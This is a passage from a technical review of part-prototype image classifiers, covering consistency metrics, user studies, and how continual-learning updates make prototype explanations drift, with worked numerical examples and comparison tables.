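| ProtoPool | 29.3% | 57.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 58.6% | 74.6% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 67.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 90.1% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 66.4% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

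Accuracy varies by less than three points across these models, while consistency ranges from 1% to 68%. ProtoPNet classifies 88% of the birds correctly, but its prototypes almost never correspond to a single body part. Its distinctiveness of 12% means that the boxes of two prototypes overlap by 88% on average, so the five rows of an explanation mostly show the same place.

Perturbation stability means little without consistency. Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can change their spatial arrangement to fit an image, scores 80% on stability but under 3% on consistency. This is probably because a prototype that responds to the background both before and after noise is added hasn't switched parts, so it counts as stable. The heat maps that Zhu, Fan and colleagues publish for ProtoPNet with the same backbone show its strongest responses scattered mostly over the background.

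Their own method finds prototypes by clustering. For each class, it collects the latent patches that belong to the bird, sorts them into five groups of roughly equal size, and makes each prototype the running average of one group. The backbone stays frozen during this step. The prototypes then stay fixed while an extra transformer block learns to separate the classes, and an additional loss pulls each patch towards its own group's prototype and away from the other four.

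Omitting parts of this procedure shows that training for better classification can make fixed prototypes less meaningful by changing the features they are compared with. Zhu, Fan and colleagues measured 78.0% accuracy and 63.7% consistency before the extra block was trained. Training the block on the classification loss alone raised accuracy to 90.8% but lowered consistency to 55.6%, although the prototype vectors had not changed. With the additional loss, accuracy was 91.0% and consistency 66.4%.

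OPAL also fixes its prototypes, but before training starts. It gives each class five output channels, which makes 1,000 on CUB. As in PIP-Net, the channels pass through a softmax and the network keeps only each channel's maximum. It scales these maxima to a vector of length one and picks the class with the nearest anchor, a fixed vector with the value 1/√5 (about 0.45) in the class's five channels and zero in all others. An image therefore matches its class best when all five channels respond equally. Because the softmax makes the channels at each position sum to 1, a class's channels can respond more strongly if they peak at different places on the bird.

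Carretero and colleagues report these values on CUB:

| Model | Consistency | Perturbation stability |
|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |

Judging by the accuracies, OPAL apparently used a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone here. Some of the other rows come from earlier papers. LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape, gets help with consistency from part outlines that another network supplies during training. PIP-Net leads on perturbation stability, perhaps because of its alignment loss.

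Removing both the softmax and the maximum from OPAL reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points (from 85.6% to 85.0%), but reduced consistency and perturbation stability by about ten points each. As with the non-parametric prototypes, a developer who measured only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

ProtoPNet's consistency is 28.3 in this table and 1.3 in the previous one, on the same dataset. The difference probably comes from the backbone, because a transformer mixes information between positions. The non-parametric prototypes also depend on the backbone, and their consistency drops from 66.4% to 47.2% with DINO ViT-B, a predecessor of DINOv2. Because consistency depends on both the prototype design and the backbone, comparing values across papers can be badly misleading.

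Schlinge and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 backbone for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They found low consistency on CUB for all three, with PIP-Net slightly ahead, and concluded that prototypes tend to capture several parts. However, they used their own version of the score. For each prototype, they measure how often its box contains each annotated part, then average these shares over the parts. If the average runs over all 15 parts, a prototype whose box contains only the beak in every photograph scores 1/15, or 6.7%, while one whose box always contains five parts scores 33%. A low score would then be weak evidence that a prototype mixes parts. Their published heat maps are better evidence, since the test image and the nearest training image often seem to show different things.

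### One location, several meanings

A prototype can land on the same part every time and still mislead a reader about what it detects there. A latent patch over a bird's foot encodes the foot's colour, outline and surface together, and the prototype may depend on only one of these. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, built a method to find out which. They trained a ProtoPNet on CUB with a DenseNet-121 backbone, then made five altered copies of each image:

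- lower contrast;
- lower saturation, meaning paler colours;
- shifted hue, so that a blue bird turns purple;
- distorted shape, by bending the image along a wave;
- reduced texture, by smoothing fine detail.

The alterations were tuned so that each moved the latent patches by the same average distance. Otherwise hue, for example, might look important just because the hue change was stronger.

The importance of a property for one image is the similarity before the alteration minus the similarity after it, measured at the same grid position. If a foot prototype has a similarity of 4.0 with the original, 3.9 with the bent copy and 2.5 with the recoloured copy, shape has an importance of 0.1 and hue 1.5. To describe the prototype in general, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues average over the training images and weight each image by its original similarity:

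importance = Σ (similarity × drop in similarity) / Σ similarity

The weights reduce the effect of images that lack the part. Suppose a second image shows no foot, and its similarity is 0.5 and drops by 0.1 when the image is recoloured. The plain average for hue would be 0.8, and the weighted average would be 1.34.

In one example, the source patch shows red webbed feet. Hue mattered most to this prototype and shape very little, although a person would probably guess that it detects webbing. The most similar test images of other species confirmed this, as they also showed red feet. Another source patch shows a red eye, but the prototype responded to light and dark stripes around the eye, so colour mattered little and birds with black eyes also matched. Four prototypes of the white pelican look nearly alike to a person, but one relies mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

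Tests based on annotated parts miss such differences. All photographs of a web-footed species with red feet show both properties, so a red detector and a web detector would respond to the same spot and get the same consistency score. The difference appears only with a bird that has just one of the properties. If the ornithologist's 50 new species include a red-footed bird without webbing, a red detector that she had labelled "webbed feet" would respond to it, even if the update changed nothing in the network.

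The method covers only five properties chosen in advance, and the alterations overlap, since smoothing away texture can also soften an outline. Its statistical support is also doubtful. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues compared importances from the training images with those from the test images and took extremely small p-values as confirmation that the two did not differ, when such values would normally indicate that they did. The matching test images are better evidence, though they cover only a few prototypes.

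### What people make of the explanations

Annotated parts only approximate a reader's understanding. Monke and colleagues' automated benchmark omits the fit between explanations and users' prior knowledge because they think only user studies can assess it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, ran a user study with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. They compared six part-prototype networks, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They used a seventh method, ACE, as a baseline. ACE groups similar image fragments into concepts but does not classify images.

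Workers had to pass a qualification test before starting, and the researchers hid check questions among the tasks. There were three tasks:

- Judging prototypes: workers saw two source patches from different methods and chose the one that better showed an identifying part of the subject. In one version they could also answer "both" or "none". They judged 1,304 pairs in that version.
- Judging matches: workers saw two prototypes, each next to the region it matched in a new image, and chose the pair whose regions showed the more similar thing. With "both" and "none" allowed, they judged 1,984 comparisons.
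- Guessing the prediction: workers saw the ten most similar prototypes with their matches, relative strengths and numbered classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They did this for 607 explanations.

The table gives the share of prototypes and matches that workers accepted when "both" and "none" were allowed, and the share of predictions they guessed correctly.

| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Predictions guessed |
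|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. A user could therefore name almost every source patch and still find that the name often fails to describe what the prototype matches in a new image. Hoffmann and colleagues exposed the same gap using noise and compression, but these images had not been altered. SPARROW ranked last for the prototypes themselves, even though its extra loss terms are supposed to make them coherent.

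The high scores for guessing predictions show that people can follow the final sum when given the similarities, but not that they understand the similarities. Each prototype came with a class number and a strength, so a worker could add up the strengths for each class without looking at the birds. Davoodi and colleagues had also removed every image for which the ten prototypes did not reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool on CUB, only 12% of decisions stayed the same with just ten prototypes, and 39% with 100.

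In an earlier framework, HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the similarity between prototypes and their matches on a graded scale, and to identify the class the model had predicted. The part-prototype networks they tested were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants also rated the similarity as poor, though they could follow ProtoTree's decision tree. Schlinge and colleagues cite HIVE as part of their evidence that users struggle to guess a model's prediction from its explanation, which seems to conflict with the 96% for ProtoPNet. Much of the difference probably comes from the displays, because HIVE hid the similarity values that Davoodi and colleagues showed.

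Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for that choice and for using graded ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each grade means. They also object to ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes, which can include part of the bird when the heat map covers only background. They outline the strongest area of the heat map instead. Both studies still found that people often fail to see the resemblance the network relies on.

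### When the background helps

A prototype that responds to open sea can raise the scores of gulls, terns and albatrosses, but it gets no credit in tests based on annotated parts because the sea contains no bird parts. Workers in Davoodi and colleagues' study would also have had to reject it, since their instructions defined a good patch as one that contained only identifying parts of the subject. Chen and colleagues remove such prototypes from ProtoPNet after training because these prototypes conflict with the aim of classifying a bird by its parts.

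The sea prototype, however, does very well by the standard of naming and predicting, since anyone can name it and predict which photographs will activate it. It is far easier to understand than the red-eye prototype that actually detects stripes. The sea is also a reasonable clue, because birdwatchers use habitat too.

The real objection to a background prototype, such as one for sea, is that it gives a weak reason for identifying a bird as a gull. The sea is evidence of where the photograph was taken, and gulls also appear in car parks. But if the explanation shows the sea, an ornithologist can notice this weakness and decide whether to accept the reason. A prototype that mixes sea with pale wings is worse for her, because its source patch may show only the wing. A clean background prototype is therefore meaningful, though she may still have good grounds to reject it. A low consistency score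 does not distinguish it from a prototype that mixes features.

It is hard to say how much background prototypes help in practice. Schlinge and colleagues applied Chen and colleagues' removal step to ProtoPNet and measured accuracy before and after:

| Dataset | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| AwA2 (animals, labelled by visible attributes) | 43.9% | 40.6% |
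| NICO (animals, with different backgrounds in training and test images) | 90.0% | 90.2% |

They conclude that the removed prototypes, which presumably showed background, played a significant role. Accuracy fell on three datasets but not on NICO, where the usual backgrounds no longer help, which would fit the sea example. But on CUB, AwA2 and NICO the changes are no larger than the variation between training runs. The removal step also selects prototypes that lack a clear link to one class, and the remaining prototypes covered about as much background as before, so it may have missed many background prototypes.

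Including background can also leave fewer prototypes for the bird. When Zhu, Fan and colleagues included background patches in their clustering, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 64.3% and consistency from 66.4% to 28.4%. Their method divides each class's patches equally among five prototypes, so a large area of sea or sky takes up prototypes that would otherwise represent the head and wings. The most direct way to check the ornithologist's sea prototype would be to test the network on gulls photographed inland. If it still recognises them, the sea was a harmless extra clue.

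## How an update changes what a prototype stands for

The ornithologist can only test the network she has now. When her colleague trains it on 50 more species, four things can change: the backbone that turns a photograph into latent patches, the prototype vectors, the weights between prototypes and classes, and the set of classes competing for the prediction. Only changes to the backbone or the prototype vectors can make a source patch misrepresent its prototype, but all four can affect how useful an old explanation is.

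### Four things that can move

Gradient descent adjusts the backbone to separate the new species. This training uses no photographs of the old species, so the ordinary loss doesn't keep a cardinal's latent patches from moving. If they move and the cardinal prototypes don't, the source claim can fail, because the patch that illustrates a prototype may no longer be close to it. The location claim could also fail. Sacha and colleagues used an extra loss to make a similarity depend mainly on the highlighted region, and later training without that loss could undo the effect.

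Prototype vectors can move even when the backbone is frozen. Suppose the classification loss covers all 200 species but the training photographs show only the 50 new ones. An old species is then never the correct label, so every training step pushes its score down. Training can lower that score by moving the old prototypes away from the latent patches of the new birds. Any such movement ends the exact match that projection created between a prototype and its source patch. PIP-Net's prototypes are output channels of the backbone, so a change in the backbone can directly change what they respond to.

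Updating the class weights changes how much each similarity counts toward a class's score, but not the similarities themselves. When Rymarczyk and colleagues examined ProtoPNet's last training stage over four tasks, they found strong and unbalanced negative weights between tasks. With such weights, a photograph's score for the cardinal class could drop mainly because the photograph resembles a species from another task. The full sum of weighted similarities would still equal the score exactly, but an explanation that listed only the cardinal's own prototypes would omit a large part of that sum.

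New competing classes also leave the old scores unchanged, but they can change the prediction and weaken a guarantee about it. In Soria and colleagues' penguin example, two similarities were enough to guarantee a prediction of royal penguin, which won by 95 points to 81 in the worst case. Suppose an update adds a rockhopper penguin class with a weight of 12 for the royal-beak prototype and zero for the others. It scores 8 × 12 = 96, which is more than the royal penguin's worst-case score of 95. The royal penguin still wins on the original photograph, with 115 points, but the two similarities no longer guarantee this.

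### A correct sum beside the wrong picture

The score claim remains true after all four changes, provided that the explanation uses the current weights. It only describes how a single prediction is calculated, and an updated ProtoPNet still computes each class score as a weighted sum of similarities. The source claim is more likely to become false because it links a similarity computed by the current network to a picture selected by an earlier version.

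An example in a two-dimensional latent space shows the difference. The prototype is at (1, 0) and ε = 0.0001. Its source patch shows a wing, and another patch in the same photograph shows background. The update moves the embeddings of both patches but not the prototype.

| Patch | Position before | d² | Similarity | Position after | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | (1, 0) | 0 | 9.21 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.45 | 1.17 |
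| Background | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.41 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.05 | 3.04 |

The update changes the prototype's best match in this photograph from the wing to the background. With a weight of 1, the prototype adds 3.04 to the class score. The explanation reports this contribution correctly but still shows a wing beside it.

The similarity score alone would not raise suspicion, since the cardinal's wing in the first section's example scored only 2.40. The heat map is a better clue because its peak is now on the background. But the box around the peak is large, so if the background patch is next to the bird, the box could easily include part of the wing too.

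The explanation keeps showing the wrong picture only because it uses a saved crop. If a developer still had the source photograph and cropped it again with the updated network, the new crop would show background.

An update changes explanations by moving latent patches relative to the prototypes. If it shifted every latent patch and every prototype by the same amount, the distances and explanations would stay the same. A source patch is especially sensitive to relative movement because it starts at distance zero, where similarity is at its maximum, so movement in any direction lowers the similarity. A relative shift of 0.1 reduces it from 9.21 to 4.61.

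### Why another projection is not available

Projection would normally restore the link between a prototype and its picture, but it has to search the old photographs, and the exemplar-free rule forbids keeping those for training. Saving the photographs' latent patches wouldn't help, because these vectors are positions in the old backbone's latent space and don't show where the new backbone would put the same wing.

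Even with the photographs, projection would not necessarily restore the wing as the prototype's meaning. In the example, the nearest latent patch is now the background at (0.9, 0.2), so projection would move the prototype there and display a piece of background. The explanation would be accurate again, but the prototype would now stand for background, and the ornithologist's note on it would be wrong.

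A different repair would preserve the prototype's meaning by encoding the old source patch with the new backbone and moving the prototype to the result, (0.4, 0.3). The wing's similarity then returns to 9.21, and the background's drops to 1.58. This requires one full photograph per prototype rather than the whole training set. The displayed crop isn't enough because a latent patch can depend on pixels far outside it. Using the photograph to reset a prototype would still break a strict exemplar-free rule.

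The theorem that Chen and colleagues proved about projection does not cover a backbone update either, because it assumes a fixed backbone. Projection moves a prototype once, by the same amount for every photograph, whereas a new backbone moves each latent patch of each photograph differently. Moving a patch changes its distance from a prototype just as moving the prototype the opposite way would, so a developer could try to apply the theorem to moving patches, but would have to check its conditions on old photographs that are no longer available.

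The reversed conditions would fail immediately for the source photograph. They limit a move to a fraction of the distance between the prototype and the nearest patch, and that distance is zero right after projection. The theorem also guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, so a bird could keep its correct label while its wing prototype turned into a background prototype.

### How other methods correct stored class means

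Other exemplar-free methods have a similar problem with a simpler object. They store the average feature vector of each old class, which goes out of date when the backbone changes. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, define the drift of a class mean as

Δ = μ(new) − μ(old)

where μ(old) is the mean of the class's images under the old backbone and μ(new) is the mean of the same images under the new one. Computing μ(new) exactly would require the old images, so methods of this kind estimate the shift from images of the new classes.

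Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025), in *EFC++*, pass each new image through a saved copy of the old backbone and through the new one, and record how far its feature vector moved. They then shift each stored mean by a weighted average of these movements:

updated mean = old mean + Σ wᵢδᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here δᵢ is the movement of new image i. The weight wᵢ is close to 1 if the old classifier would have given the image nearly the same class probabilities as the stored mean, and close to 0 if the probabilities would have been very different. Suppose the old mean is (1, 0) and there are two new images. The first has weight 0.9 and moved by (−0.5, 0.2), and the second has weight 0.1 and moved by (0.1, 0.8). The estimated shift is (−0.44, 0.26), so the updated mean is (0.56, 0.26).

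The weighted average comes from an earlier method, SDC (semantic drift compensation). EFC++ keeps the formula but calculates the weights with a matrix that measures how strongly movement in each direction of feature space affects the classifier's predictions. It also uses this matrix to constrain the backbone during training, penalising movement mainly in the directions that matter for old classes.

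Magistri and colleagues compared the estimates with the true means, which they calculated from the old images for this test only. The table gives final accuracy over all classes. The networks started from random weights and learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 or the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K in equal groups.

| Dataset and number of tasks | Means left unchanged | Estimated means | True means |
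|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 46.30% | 47.52% | 49.22% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 31.71% | 33.71% | 37.04% |
| ImageNet-1K, 10 | 43.65% | 44.72% | 49.95% |
| ImageNet-1K, 20 | 34.00% | 37.46% | 44.92% |

The estimates helped in every case, but only 17% to 42% as much as the true means did. Starting from random weights is a hard test because the backbone has to change a lot. When the network first learned half of the classes together, its class means moved less. Part-prototype networks usually start from pretrained backbones, so they may also drift less.

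Most earlier corrections train the network first and estimate the shift afterwards. BiCyc, the method in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, learns the correction during training. It uses the old and new features of each new image to fit two maps, one from old features to new and one from new to old. Another loss penalises any change in a feature vector after it is mapped to the other feature space and back, which discourages the maps from merging directions that distinguish the old classes.

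Xu and Krawczyk also prove that the choice between two classes stays the same if the errors in the mapped means and covariances are small enough relative to the gap between the two scores. Unlike the projection theorem, this result allows the backbone to change. But it applies to whole-image statistics, and measuring the errors for old classes directly requires old images. BiCyc improved accuracy for networks trained from scratch, but for pretrained networks on fine-grained classes, the usual situation for part prototypes, it is reported only as competitive.

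Xu and Krawczyk (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that correcting the means is not enough, because a mean carries little information about where its class borders others. They sample points around an old mean, mix each with a nearby feature vector from another class, and train the classifier on the mixtures as examples of the old class. Each mixture stays closer to the old class than to the other class. This may help the classifier keep its old boundaries, but no mixture is the feature vector of an actual photograph, so none can supply a source patch.

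### Could the correction move a part prototype?

In ProtoPNet, the same idea would mean finding patches in the new photographs that were similar to a prototype in the old network's latent space, measuring how the update moved them, and moving the prototype with them. Each new photograph provides 49 pairs of old and new latent patches, and most new birds have visible wings, so there would be plenty of data. In the worked example, if similar wings moved by (−0.6, 0.3), the corrected prototype would be at (0.4, 0.3), where its source patch now is.

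Rymarczyk and colleagues left SDC out of their experiments because it requires a metric loss, which trains a network through distances between feature vectors, and they thought adapting it to an interpretable model would not be straightforward. EFC++ has since applied SDC's formula to an ordinary softmax classifier, so the metric loss requirement looks like less of an obstacle.

Accuracy is the bigger problem, because a partial correction can strengthen the wrong match. Suppose the estimate had the right direction but covered only 40% of the shift, leaving the prototype at (0.76, 0.12). The wing's similarity would rise from 1.17 to 1.97, but the background's would also rise, from 3.04 to 3.67, because the prototype would have moved closer to both.

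A classifier based on class means tolerates errors in prototype position better than ProtoPNet does. In EFC++, movement affects the predictions in only 99 of the 512 dimensions after 100 classes, always one fewer than the number of classes. Errors in the other dimensions don't affect the classifier. ProtoPNet measures Euclidean distance, so an error in any direction separates a prototype from its source patch, and the logarithm in its similarity score makes the score drop sharply even when the error is small.

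The new species may also lack the part that a prototype represents. If none of them has red webbed feet, their photographs are poor evidence of how the backbone now encodes such feet. PIP-Net has no prototype vector to move, so a correction would have to alter the layers that produce its channels. For ProtoPNet, the method seems worth trying alongside limits on how much the backbone may change, but the old source patches would still need checking.

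### Old accuracy can survive while representations change

Research on representational drift suggests that steady accuracy on the old species does not show that their explanations are still sound. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines this drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance on the task. If performance changes too, the paper calls the change learning or forgetting.

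In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) tested how much drift different training methods produce. They trained a ResNet-18 on a sequence of image-classification tasks from ImageNet. After each task, they showed the network the same held-out images from the first task and compared its internal activity with that of earlier versions.

- Replay retained the old tasks best, but the representations of the old images drifted steadily further as the network learned more tasks.
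- LwF, which trains the updated network to reproduce the old outputs, led to intermediate drift and retained old tasks better than unprotected training.
- EWC, which penalises changes to important parameters, nearly froze the representations at the strength used, and the network learned later tasks poorly.

With replay and LwF, later layers changed faster than early ones. This is a problem for part prototypes, because a part-prototype network compares its prototypes with the output of the backbone's last layers.

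Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks. With replay, its accuracy stayed at 95% or higher in almost every test of a task it had learned. Yet the correlation between its early and late activity on the same trials fell to 0.59 across the full sequence, a change that would be easy to miss from accuracy alone.

One experiment tested whether drift could simply be suppressed by adding a penalty to replay for changes in the first task's representations. Stronger penalties reduced drift more but also made the network worse at learning new tasks, while accuracy on the first task stayed about the same. The penalty may have blocked useful changes other than drift, so this doesn't show that drift itself helps learning. A more selective penalty might impair learning less.

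Si and Qin did not match the methods on how well they learned new tasks or retained old ones, so the results do not rank the methods fairly. The network was also given the task label for each image, and drift may look different in class-incremental learning, where that label is not available.

These networks also had no part prototypes, and their ordinary classifiers could adjust to the drifting features during replay. The similarities among the old images changed much less than the individual activity patterns, but this helps ProtoPNet little if its prototypes stay fixed while the images around them move together.

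Replay does not ensure that a ProtoPNet's patches stay near the right prototypes, because the cluster cost in the training loss only requires some latent patch of a photograph to be close to some prototype of its species. In the worked example, the background patch meets this requirement better than the wing does, with a squared distance of 0.05 rather than 0.45. Replay could therefore preserve a species' accuracy and still let a wing prototype become a background prototype. However, it would keep some of the photographs needed to detect this change.

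Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, studied the directions in which representations drift. They trained four pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with replay and identified the 8 to 24 main directions in which representations moved during the second task. Later changes were still larger along these directions than along comparable random ones. When two copies of a network were trained on different second tasks and then trained identically, each copy still tended to change along the directions from its own second task.

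Deng and colleagues then penalised movement of old images in these directions. This slowed new learning more than restricting random directions did, even after they matched the amount of movement removed. The effects on old tasks were less consistent. Protecting old prototypes may therefore slow the learning of new species because that learning requires movement in the same directions. But their measure subtracts any shift that all images share, and such a shift matters in ProtoPNet if the prototypes do not move too.

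### When an explanation ought to change

Some changes to an explanation are justified, because whether a feature is a good reason for choosing a species depends on which other species are possible. Researchers in continual learning nevertheless tend to treat a changed explanation as a fault. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026), for example, introduces a method, C³L, to reduce explanation drift.

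Suppose the golden-winged warbler is the only one of the first 150 species with a certain yellow wing stripe, and one of the 50 new species has the same stripe. Before the update, the stripe was a good reason to choose the warbler, but afterwards it only narrows the choice to two species. If the warbler scores 4 points for the stripe and 2 for the head in a photograph, and the new species scores 4 for its own stripe prototype and 0.5 for the head, the warbler wins by 6 to 4.5. The head accounts for the whole difference, but an explanation that ranks the warbler's prototypes by similarity still puts the stripe first.

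If the network had learned all 200 species together, training would have discouraged the stripe prototype. Chen and colleagues designed the separation cost to penalise a prototype that also matches other species, so that the prototypes of a class represent what is characteristic of it. An update that leaves every old explanation unchanged can therefore preserve a reason that joint training would probably have replaced.

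An update can change the reasons for a classification without changing what the network's existing prototypes mean. It could give the stripe less weight and the head more, or add a prototype for a feature that only the warbler has. The stripe prototype would still respond to stripes, its source patch would still be accurate, and the ornithologist's note on it would still be valid. She should hear about the new weights, but she would not have to inspect the old prototypes again.

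If the stripe prototype starts responding to background, its meaning has changed, and adding the new species doesn't justify the change. A shift from the stripe in general to its width is harder to judge. It is a sensible response to the new species, because the warbler's stripe is slightly wider, but the old source patch no longer fully shows what the prototype responds to, even if the stripe in it is wide. The ornithologist would need new examples to see that width matters, and an exemplar-free update has no old photographs to choose them from.

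A change in a prototype's meaning can be an improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues' networks relied on compression artefacts, although their explanations showed ordinary bird parts. If training on another archive made a wing prototype depend less on such artefacts and more on the wing, its similarities would change and its source patch would become a more accurate explanation. Without old photographs in the training data, such an improvement would depend largely on luck.

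The ornithologist can often tell the two kinds of change apart by running her own test photographs through both versions of the network. If a prototype gives the same similarities in the same places but has more or less weight in the prediction, the network's reasons for the prediction have changed. If it now responds to different parts of the same photographs, its meaning has changed and it needs a new picture. The exemplar-free rule allows this check because it restricts only the images used for training.

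## Measuring drift in prototype explanations

Running the same photographs through the old and new networks produces a pair of similarity maps for each prototype and photograph. If the ornithologist tests the ten prototypes of each of her 150 old species on 30 photographs of that species, she gets 45,000 pairs, far too many to inspect. She therefore needs a measure of how much each prototype has changed. Several such measures exist, but each fails to detect some kind of change that would make her notes wrong.

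### Average change in similarity

Rymarczyk and colleagues define interpretability concept drift (ICD) as the average absolute change in similarity over the grid:

ICD = mean over all cells (i, j) of | sim(pᵗ⁻¹, zᵗᵢⱼ) − sim(pᵗ, zᵗᵢⱼ) |

Here pᵗ⁻¹ and pᵗ are the same prototype before and after training on task t, and zᵗᵢⱼ is the latent patch in row i and column j. If the four similarities in a 2 × 2 map change from 4, 1, 1 and 0 to 3, 1, 2 and 0, the ICD is 0.5.

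The notation is misleading because the same zᵗ appears in both terms. Taken literally, the formula compares the old and new prototype vectors with the same latent patch, so it would be zero whenever the prototype doesn't move. In the earlier example, an update moved a wing patch away from its prototype and a background patch towards it. The literal ICD is zero in that case, even though the explanation now shows the wrong picture.

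Rymarczyk and colleagues evidently intend each model to compute its own latent patch, with the superscript on z marking the task that supplies the image. They use the same difference in a training penalty, and explain there that the old similarity comes from the model stored before task t. On this reading, the ICD in the wing example is 0.22 if the photograph's other 47 patches stay where they are. The measure therefore captures the combined movement of the backbone and the prototype. Computing the literal version as well would show how much of the change came from the prototype vector.

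The definition covers one prototype and one image, and does not specify which images to average over. The training penalty has to use photographs of the new species, but these are a poor test of old explanations. A backbone can preserve a wing prototype's response to the new species while shifting the latent patches of old species such as cardinals, so an evaluation should use held-out photographs of the old species.

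ICD values are also hard to compare between networks. ProtoPNet's similarity uses the squared distance, whereas the ICICLE paper writes the formula without the square. With ε = 0.0001, moving a patch from distance 0 to 0.1 lowers the similarity by 4.6 with the square and 6.8 without it. In PIP-Net, a similarity can change by at most 1.

### Overlap of the highlighted regions

Rymarczyk and colleagues measure drift in their experiments with intersection over union (IoU). A threshold turns each similarity map into a highlighted region, and IoU is the area that the old and new regions share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. Two regions of equal size that share two thirds of their cells score 0.5.

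The paper's main text and appendix specify neither the threshold nor the images, and both can change the result considerably. Sacha and colleagues keep the top 10% of the enlarged map. Schlinge and colleagues, in one of their measures, rescale each map from 0 to 1 and keep everything above 0.5. Both rules are relative to the map itself, so a uniform fall in similarity doesn't change the region they select. It can change the region selected by a fixed threshold. If a uniform fall lowers the peak from 6 to 5 and the threshold is 5.5, the new region is empty and the IoU is 0, whereas either relative rule would give 1.

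A percentile threshold also highlights something in every photograph, even those that don't show the part. When a crest prototype is applied to a bird without a crest, the top 10% of the map may be little more than noise. Two random regions of five cells on a 7 × 7 grid have an average IoU of about 0.06, so including many such photographs would make a sound prototype look unstable.

Averaging over updates can hide how far an explanation has drifted by the last one. Rymarczyk and colleagues describe their IoU as tracking a prototype's highlighted region from the task that introduced it through all later tasks. The overall means in their table closely match an average that weights the first three groups of species three to two to one, which is the number of later updates each group went through in a four-task run, so early comparisons apparently count as much as late ones. If a prototype's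 IoU is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 after successive updates, its average is 0.7, but an ornithologist using the latest network sees the explanation with an IoU of 0.5.

### Average change per class

Di Valerio and colleagues plot the "average difference of activation values over classes" for CIP-Net. They compare the current network with the network after the first task in one plot and after the previous task in another. They give no formula and do not say which images they used.

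Several calculations would fit that description. Suppose a class relies on four prototypes, and the presence score of one falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The average change is 0.2 over those four prototypes but only 0.001 over all 768 channels of the backbone. If another prototype also rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the signed average is zero, while the average absolute change doubles. If "activation" means the presence score, which is the highest value anywhere in the image, the measure does not capture location, so a prototype could move from the bird's head to a twig and keep its score of 0.9.

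Comparing each version of the network with both the previous version and the first is a good idea, because small changes can add up. If a presence score falls by 0.05 at each of the 19 updates in a 20-task sequence, every comparison with the previous version shows a change of 0.05, but the final comparison with the first version shows a change of 0.95. ICD compares only successive versions, so it can miss this accumulation. However, the first version is the wrong reference for a prototype that acquired its meaning in the third task, because that learning would count as drift. The reference for each prototype should instead be the version in which someone first used it to explain a prediction.

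### Location, strength and rank

The tests that change an image and keep the network fixed offer more detailed measures. To measure drift, a researcher would instead use them to compare how the old and new networks process the same image. The measures are easy to confuse because Schlinge and colleagues renamed two of Sacha and colleagues' measures and reused the old abbreviations for different ones.

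| What changes | Sacha and colleagues | Schlinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the highlighted region (1 − IoU) | PLC | VLC |
| Highest similarity, relative to its old value | PAC | PSC |
| Grid cell of the highest similarity, in steps along rows and columns | none | PLC |
| Region above half of the map's range (1 − IoU) | none | PALC |
| Similarities over the whole map | none | PAC |
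| Rank among the other prototypes | PRC | PRC |

The definition of whole-map PAC is ambiguous. Schlinge and colleagues describe it as independent of location, which would require sorting each map's values before comparing them, but their formula shows no sorting. If a map's only peak moves to another cell, the measure is 0% with sorting and 100% without it.

Several of these measures need changes before they can compare model versions. Sacha and colleagues average the signed relative drop in similarity. This causes no problem in their benchmark because the attack is designed to lower similarity. After a model update, however, some similarities will rise, and a 50% rise would cancel a 50% fall. Schlinge and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value.

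Rank has a different problem because new classes can lower it. Sacha and colleagues count how many prototypes of other classes exceed the one under test. With ten prototypes per class, 50 new species add 500 prototypes to the comparison, and the cardinal's wing prototype could drop 30 places without any change in its own response. Counting only prototypes that existed before the update removes this effect. The number of new prototypes that rank higher helps explain changed predictions, but it isn't evidence that the old prototype has drifted.

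The average also depends on which prototypes it includes. Sacha and colleagues test only the prototype with the highest similarity in each image, and Schlinge and colleagues test the top five. Selecting prototypes with the old network alone would miss one that was inactive before the update and now responds strongly to branches. Taking the top five from both the old and new networks would include it.

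### Cases that separate the measures

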